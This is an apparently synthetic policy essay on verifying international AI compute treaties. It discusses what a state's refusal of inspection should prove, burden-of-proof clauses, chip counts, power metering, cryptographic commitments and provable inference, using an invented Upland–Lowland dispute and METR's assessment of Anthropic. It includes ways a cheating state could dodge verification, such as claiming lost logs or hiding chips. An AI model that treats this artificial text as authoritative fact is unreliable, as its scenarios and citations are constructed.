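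If a state owned a million H100 chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, 10,000 would be missing. If connected, those chips could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. But they might instead be broken, miscounted or still in a warehouse. As with Iraq's missing bombs, the gap in the accounts does not show that the chips exist, let alone that anyone is using them.

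States can use satellites and intelligence agencies to roughly track another country's investments in chips and electricity, but without that country's co-operation they cannot reliably tell what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore concentrate on checks in which the inspected state, which they call the Prover, actively helps demonstrate its compliance. The Prover then does most of the practical work of producing evidence, but this does not settle the legal question of who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

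They deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as armies and intelligence services using AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. One scheme they describe would put verification devices in data centres and create a separate data centre whose hardware and code both sides have checked. This second centre could run calculations on confidential records without exposing them. A state might then show that its training runs stayed below a limit without revealing what it was training.

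In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified with existing technology, but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even after that. Until suitable verification devices exist, a state may be unable to prove its compliance without exposing its secrets, so a refusal of access is weak evidence against it. Refusing a well-tested device that disclosed only the size of a training run would be much stronger evidence.

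### Inspections that no state has to request

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

A new international organisation would collect data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that operators volunteer. If a data centre declared as a weather forecasting facility suddenly used far more power for three weeks, the system would flag it and inspectors would visit the site. Inspectors would also routinely visit the largest facilities, and states could still request inspections.

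An automatic trigger would remove one honest reason for refusing access, the suspicion that a rival invented the accusation to get inside a secret site. But the power surge might come from a new cooling system or an extra customer, and the inspected state can still refuse entry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not address what a refusal would mean or whether a sudden stop in the voluntary measurements would count as one.

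How much a refusal can prove depends on the quality of the evidence that triggered the request for access. Suppose 5 of every 100 flagged sites hide banned training, and violators are nine times as likely as compliant states to refuse. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. If good intelligence had already put the chance at 20 per cent, the same refusal would raise it to about 69 per cent. An automatic system that flags many innocent sites would therefore need a second check before anyone drew a conclusion from a refusal.

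The proposal draws on a database of arms control treaties at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, covering 99 verification arrangements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral arrangements. In multilateral treaties, an international body carried out the verification almost half the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that such bodies used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. That supports their plan for continuous monitoring with visits as a backup, although the pattern may reflect the particular needs of nuclear inspectors, since the IAEA's cameras and seals are the leading example of remote monitoring.

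They also found that all ten clauses forbidding interference with other states' satellites and similar means of surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties. The MIRI draft would put both kinds of clause in a treaty open to all states. Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, so the idea is less novel than it appears from the count. A ban on concealment is useful when a state refuses entry, because satellites may show that the state has hidden something even if they cannot show what.

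Andersson Sundén and colleagues see limits to the comparison with older treaties. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing for a substance. That makes it harder to design a check that shows whether a developer is complying without disclosing anything else. A limit on FLOP partly solves this, because inspectors can measure computation without judging the model. But the MIRI draft would also have inspectors read the training code to confirm that it uses only approved techniques.

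Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify* (September 2026), used the same database to score treaties from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. One of their six measures is whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or reject them. The START I treaty on nuclear arms scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed system of inspection, scored 18.82. The exact figures depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, but they conclude that automatic triggers and deep access matter most where cheating is most likely. They expect deep access to be much harder to obtain for AI, and think reporting duties and automatic triggers are more feasible. None of the six measures covers what a treaty provides for after a refusal, so the scores cannot show whether presuming a violation would make states more willing to let inspectors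 in.

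## Should an AI agreement put the burden of proof on a state that invokes secrecy?

The draft AI treaties do not specify what a refused inspection proves. Under European product law, courts presume that a product is defective when its manufacturer disobeys a court's disclosure order. Negotiators could copy this rule and presume that a state has broken an AI agreement if it cites secrecy to keep inspectors out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions this option in a footnote, along with the milder one of defining the refusal as a procedural violation. The paper cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for the presumption, but this precedent is weak because the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing access, not for hiding plutonium.

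A better rule would let a state keep its secret but require it to offer some other proof, and would allow a tribunal to infer a specific fact if the state also refuses to do that. A full presumption against the state would probably be a mistake, as would letting it close a site without consequence.

Suppose that Upland and Lowland, the invented neighbours from the mercury dispute, have joined an agreement that bans training any AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP unless international supervisors watch the run. Upland's navy has a classified data centre with about 20,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. The centre's power use jumps from 8 megawatts to 28 and stays there for 60 days. Lowland notices the extra heat in satellite images and asks for an inspection, but Upland refuses on grounds of naval secrecy. At 40 per cent of their top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the chips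 could have reached the limit in about two weeks and four times the limit in 60 days.

### The case for shifting the burden

Upland knows what its chips did during those 60 days, and Lowland has no good way to find out from outside. Harack and colleagues note that an observer would struggle to tell one kind of work from another, even with plenty of data on hardware use.

That is a good reason to make Upland produce evidence, but it does not settle who should lose if the evidence is still unclear. The ICJ drew this distinction in Croatia v. Serbia but attached no consequence to a failure to co-operate, so an AI agreement would have to add one.

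Delay may also help a violator more than it did under older treaties. Inspectors could still dig up parts of Syria's reactor long after the bombing. A training run may be over in weeks, and the finished model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, so a state that argued about access for two months could keep the model and wipe the chips. A presumption would not prevent this, because it would apply only after the refusal, and the state would still have the model. A quick interim order would do more, because inspectors could require Upland to preserve its logs, fit a sealed power meter and briefly pause any job above a set size without deciding whether it had cheated.

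The hardest argument to answer is that governments will overuse a plea of secrecy if it has no consequences for them. If the plea ends every inquiry, a government can move its restricted training onto a naval base and call the building secret. British officials made a similar calculation about their naval orders in 1949. Refusing access must therefore have a consequence, but that consequence can depend on what Upland does after pleading secrecy. A navy with real secrets can usually offer an alternative to full access, while a government using secrecy only as an excuse has to find a reason to reject every alternative.

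### The case against

A presumption would require Upland to prove that something did not happen. It would be unfair to make Upland show that nobody had trained a banned model anywhere in the country, but Lowland is asking only about one building, 60 days and a limited number of chips. The more of the computing Upland can account for, the less could have been used for a banned run. This accounting depends on an accurate chip count, because Upland might have made or bought more chips in secret.

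Armed forces also have many lawful reasons to do large amounts of computing in secret. Upland's navy might have been sorting years of sonar recordings, breaking codes or simulating a warhead, and it would turn inspectors away for any of these. If inspectors can only be given full entry or none, its refusal is weak evidence of a breach. Governments can reduce this problem when they build new AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends putting them well away from sensitive military installations, so that monitoring them exposes less. That does not help with existing sites, but a state that signed the agreement and then built its largest AI cluster inside a naval base would have a poor excuse for refusing inspection.

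Disclosure can do more damage at a data centre than at a nuclear plant, because an inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would leave with the model itself. The navy's data might also reveal which waters it watches, and Harack and colleagues point out that armed forces may not want a rival to know where their chips are. Technical checks could settle a narrow question without exposing any of this, but most are still immature.

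Powerful states might refuse to join an agreement that puts the burden of proof on a state that invokes secrecy. The major powers accepted challenge inspections for chemical weapons only with managed access. Iraq did have to prove that it had disarmed, but the Security Council imposed that duty after Iraq lost a war. Supporters of a strict rule can reply that weak verification also keeps states out, since a government that fears secret cheating may not want to bind itself. Both concerns are reasonable. Strong duties to provide evidence would reassure governments that fear cheating, and powerful states would find such duties easier to accept than an automatic finding of guilt.

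A rival could also use accusations to spy. If a refusal counted as guilt, Lowland could accuse Upland on thin evidence and get either access to Upland's naval base or a finding against Upland. Neutral inspectors, a requirement for prima facie evidence, and a penalty for abusive requests, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would help. Any clause needs these safeguards, but a presumption needs the strictest ones because it makes a weak accusation more useful to the accuser.

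### What Anthropic redacted

In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the independent evaluator METR study some of its most sensitive data, but withheld most of the best evidence from everyone else. Anthropic wanted METR to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the material included training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

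METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

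Data on how quickly a laboratory is improving its models, and why, would help an evaluator judge the pace of improvement, but it would also help a competitor match it. Anthropic therefore had a legitimate reason for secrecy, and the redactions are poor evidence that it was hiding bad news. A company with no bad news to hide would probably have redacted the same figures, and the published conclusion was already serious. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who guessed what it showed could easily have been wrong.

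METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with access to confidential material can therefore disagree publicly without disclosing that material.

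Everyone else still has to trust the reviewer. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping the material from the public but does not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the company.

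An AI agreement should adopt Byrne's distinction and require a state to give separate reasons for withholding information from the public and from an agreed reviewer. In 1949 Britain had reason to withhold its naval orders from the public but, according to the Admiralty's own advice, hardly any reason to withhold them from an agreed reviewer.

However, Anthropic is a company, not a state. It volunteered for the assessment and kept control over what METR could publish. Legislators can subpoena a company in their own country but not a foreign navy. Anthropic also presumably trusted METR not to pass its data to a competitor, while Upland would worry that any inspector might be working for Lowland.

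### What Upland could offer instead

Upland could answer much of Lowland's question without letting inspectors see its work. The navy could cover its screens and let inspectors count the chips by checking serial numbers on the racks, which would establish the maximum computing possible. If they found only 4,000 AI chips, with ordinary servers using the rest of the power, those chips could have performed about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days at the same 40 per cent rate. That is below the limit, so the inquiry could probably end.

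Power records show when the chips were busy and roughly how hard they worked, but not what they were doing, because training a new model and running a finished one both use a lot of power. Baker and colleagues therefore describe a method in which inspectors would estimate the total computing from sensors such as power meters, then check that the declared jobs were genuine and added up to that total.

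With 20,000 chips, the total for Upland's data centre is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the navy can prove what 76 per cent of that was for, the remainder is too small for a run above the limit, so it could keep nearly a quarter of its work secret. But this allowance depends on the estimate of the chips' efficiency, and at 60 per cent of top speed Upland would have to account for 84 per cent. The allowance also covers only those 60 days, because leaving a quarter of the work unexplained for any longer could conceal a banned run.

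Upland could use cryptographic commitments to prove what its declared jobs were. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it will not match a different file substituted later. The navy would hand over commitments to its code and data as each job ran. Inspectors would later pick some jobs at random, and a small cluster of computers that both sides had checked and guarded would rerun parts of them. The cluster would report only whether the work matched what Upland had declared, so no inspector would need to see a sonar recording. This would have to be routine before any dispute began, because Upland could not make the commitments after the event.

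Two practical problems could hurt an honest navy. First, Baker and colleagues explain that the same model can give slightly different results when run twice, for example because chips add rounded numbers in a different order. They think engineers can remove these differences, but if Upland has not done so, the results of an honest job may not match. Second, the checks need old data. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing it adds only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model, but the secret data could leak. One remedy they suggest is to keep it for a short time, perhaps days, but then an inspection two months later might find it gone.

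Cryptographers are also developing proofs that do not require anyone to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Upland's navy might use them to show that its chips were running a model it had already declared. The proofs do not cover training, and the prototype is slow. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE [mixture-of-experts] models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that figure measures computation, proving one response in a thousand would add 7 to 10 per cent to the navy's computing.

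A tribunal could not yet rely heavily on security features in chips or on external sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both until research makes substantial progress. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, low-tech methods are likely to be critical if states need verification soon. For now, that would mean chip counts, electricity records, interviews and whistleblowers. Negotiators can also write rules that require less disclosure. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a state may own, for example, inspectors would not need to check what the chips are doing, but they would still have to look for hidden ones.

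### One data centre under four clauses

An agreement could deal with Upland's refusal in at least four ways.

| Clause | What it provides | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| No consequence | A state may withhold whatever it considers secret | Article XXI(a) in trade law |
| Permitted inference | The tribunal may infer a named fact from the refusal | Article 72(7) of the Rome Statute |
| Other proof first | The state must offer another way to answer the question, and the tribunal may infer a named fact only if it refuses that too | The chemical weapons treaty's duty to offer alternatives, with an inference added |
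| Presumed breach | The state has broken the agreement unless it proves otherwise | The EU's rule on defective products |

Suppose the navy either used a declared model to sort sonar recordings, which is lawful, or trained a banned one. If refusing access has no consequence, Lowland loses either way, because heat from a building does not prove that anyone trained a model there. The navy keeps its secrets, along with the banned model if it trained one. Lowland remains suspicious and may start a secret training run of its own.

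If the agreement permits an inference, the tribunal has to name what it wants to see. The obvious choice is the data centre's job log, which lists how many chips each job used and for how long. When Upland withholds it, the tribunal might infer that the log shows one job occupying most of the chips for most of the 60 days. But sorting ten years of recordings might also be a single job of that size, so Lowland would need other evidence that the job was training. Judges might also disagree about whether to draw the inference at all, because the log could name ships and missions, which is a good reason to withhold it. Upland could not predict whether a given panel would accept that reason.

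If Upland must offer other proof first, its refusal to open the building begins a negotiation. Inspectors ask in writing whether the site carried out more than 10^25 FLOP of training between two dates, and Upland proposes ways to answer. The honest navy offers a chip count and its power records, then has the trusted cluster check its sonar jobs until the checks account for 80 per cent of the site's computing. Lowland learns roughly how big the data centre is, but very little about what the navy does there.

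The cheating navy would probably offer the chip count and power records too, because Lowland could already estimate both. But it cannot account for enough of the computing. If it will not let anyone check its jobs and gives no convincing reason, the tribunal may infer that the site carried out a training run above the limit in those 60 days, but not what the model was for or that Upland has trained others elsewhere.

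A cleverer cheat would claim to have lost its logs. An honest navy might really have lost them, so the tribunal would have to ask for other evidence, such as interviews with the operators, and might never get an answer. This is the clause's main weakness, and the agreement could reduce it by making record-keeping a separate duty with its own modest penalty.

Under a presumption of breach, Upland is treated as in breach as soon as it turns the inspectors away. It can clear itself with the same evidence it would give under a duty to offer other proof, so an honest navy with good records is still cleared, after some weeks as a presumed violator. But if the evidence is poor, because Upland deleted its data on schedule or a job failed to match due to rounding, the honest navy loses under the presumption, whereas under the duty to offer other proof Lowland would still have to prove its case. The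 presumption would also catch more cheats, which might justify it if honest states could nearly always clear themselves. However, the technical checks are not ready, so for now many honest states would probably fail to do so.

### Iraq's errors as tests

The mistakes that governments and their analysts made about Iraq before the 2003 invasion suggest four tests for each clause.

| Test | No consequence | Permitted inference | Other proof first | Presumed breach |
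|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for innocent reasons | Yes | If the judges choose | Yes | Only if the state disproves the breach |
| Accepts that records can be lost | Yes | If the judges choose | Yes, if the state offers another check | No |
| Gives weight to later clean inspections | No finding to revise | Needs a review rule | Needs a review rule | Only if they disprove the breach |
| Keeps an inference from authorising force | No inference to misuse | Needs an express ban | Needs an express ban | Needs an express ban |

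The clause without consequences protects a state with an innocent reason for secrecy, but only because it never leads to a conclusion, so it is also useless against a cheat. A presumption protects such a state least. Under one, it would not have helped Saddam that he feared inspectors would expose his bodyguards, or that Iraq had destroyed its records years earlier. Under a duty to offer other proof, an innocent reason becomes a practical problem to solve. If Upland is worried about sonar data, for example, inspectors can look for a check that avoids it.

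Any clause that allows an inference needs a separate rule for later inspections. Suppose the tribunal infers a banned run, and a year later a new government in Upland opens the data centre, where inspectors find only sonar software. One clean visit would be weak evidence, because the navy could have carried the model out on a few drives. It should still count, and count more if staff interviews and old power records support it. The agreement could let Upland request a review whenever it has new evidence. It could also cancel the inference after two years unless the tribunal renews it on grounds other than the original refusal.

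The agreement should state that neither a refusal of access nor an inference from one entitles anyone to attack, sabotage or seize a data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has no such sentence. Such a sentence would prevent a government that had already decided on war from claiming that the treaty supported it, though it would not stop that government from going to war.

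### Who should decide, and what should follow

Inspectors should not also judge the case. Their report would list what they asked for, what Upland offered and how much computing remained unexplained. A small panel of judges and engineers from countries acceptable to both sides would decide whether Upland's offer was reasonable and whether to draw an inference. A council of governments would decide on penalties. Baker and colleagues point to a similar division in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA verifies compliance and mostly leaves enforcement to states. Neither Upland nor Lowland should vote on the case, just as neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on whether to stop a chemical weapons inspection.

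Great powers may insist on a veto over penalties, as the United States and China would have in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, but they should not have a veto over the panel. If they accepted the panel's jurisdiction, its published finding might be the only consequence they ever faced, though it would still help other governments decide whether to keep complying.

Since an inference may be wrong, the council should choose penalties it can reverse. Upland might have to accept sealed power meters and more frequent chip counts for a year. If it still would not answer, other members could suspend sales of AI chips to it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification devices that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This matters particularly for armed forces, because a rival that could switch off the navy's computers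 would have a weapon against it.

A state that invokes secrecy should have the burden of proof when it asks for something, such as permission for a large training run or for more chips. If it cannot show that its existing chips comply, the request can be refused without anyone calling the state a violator. When another state accuses it of a past breach, the accuser should keep the burden. The embargo on Iraq shows how putting the burden on the requesting state can go wrong, since a state that can never prove enough is in effect under a permanent penalty. The agreement should therefore list in advance what proof will be sufficient.
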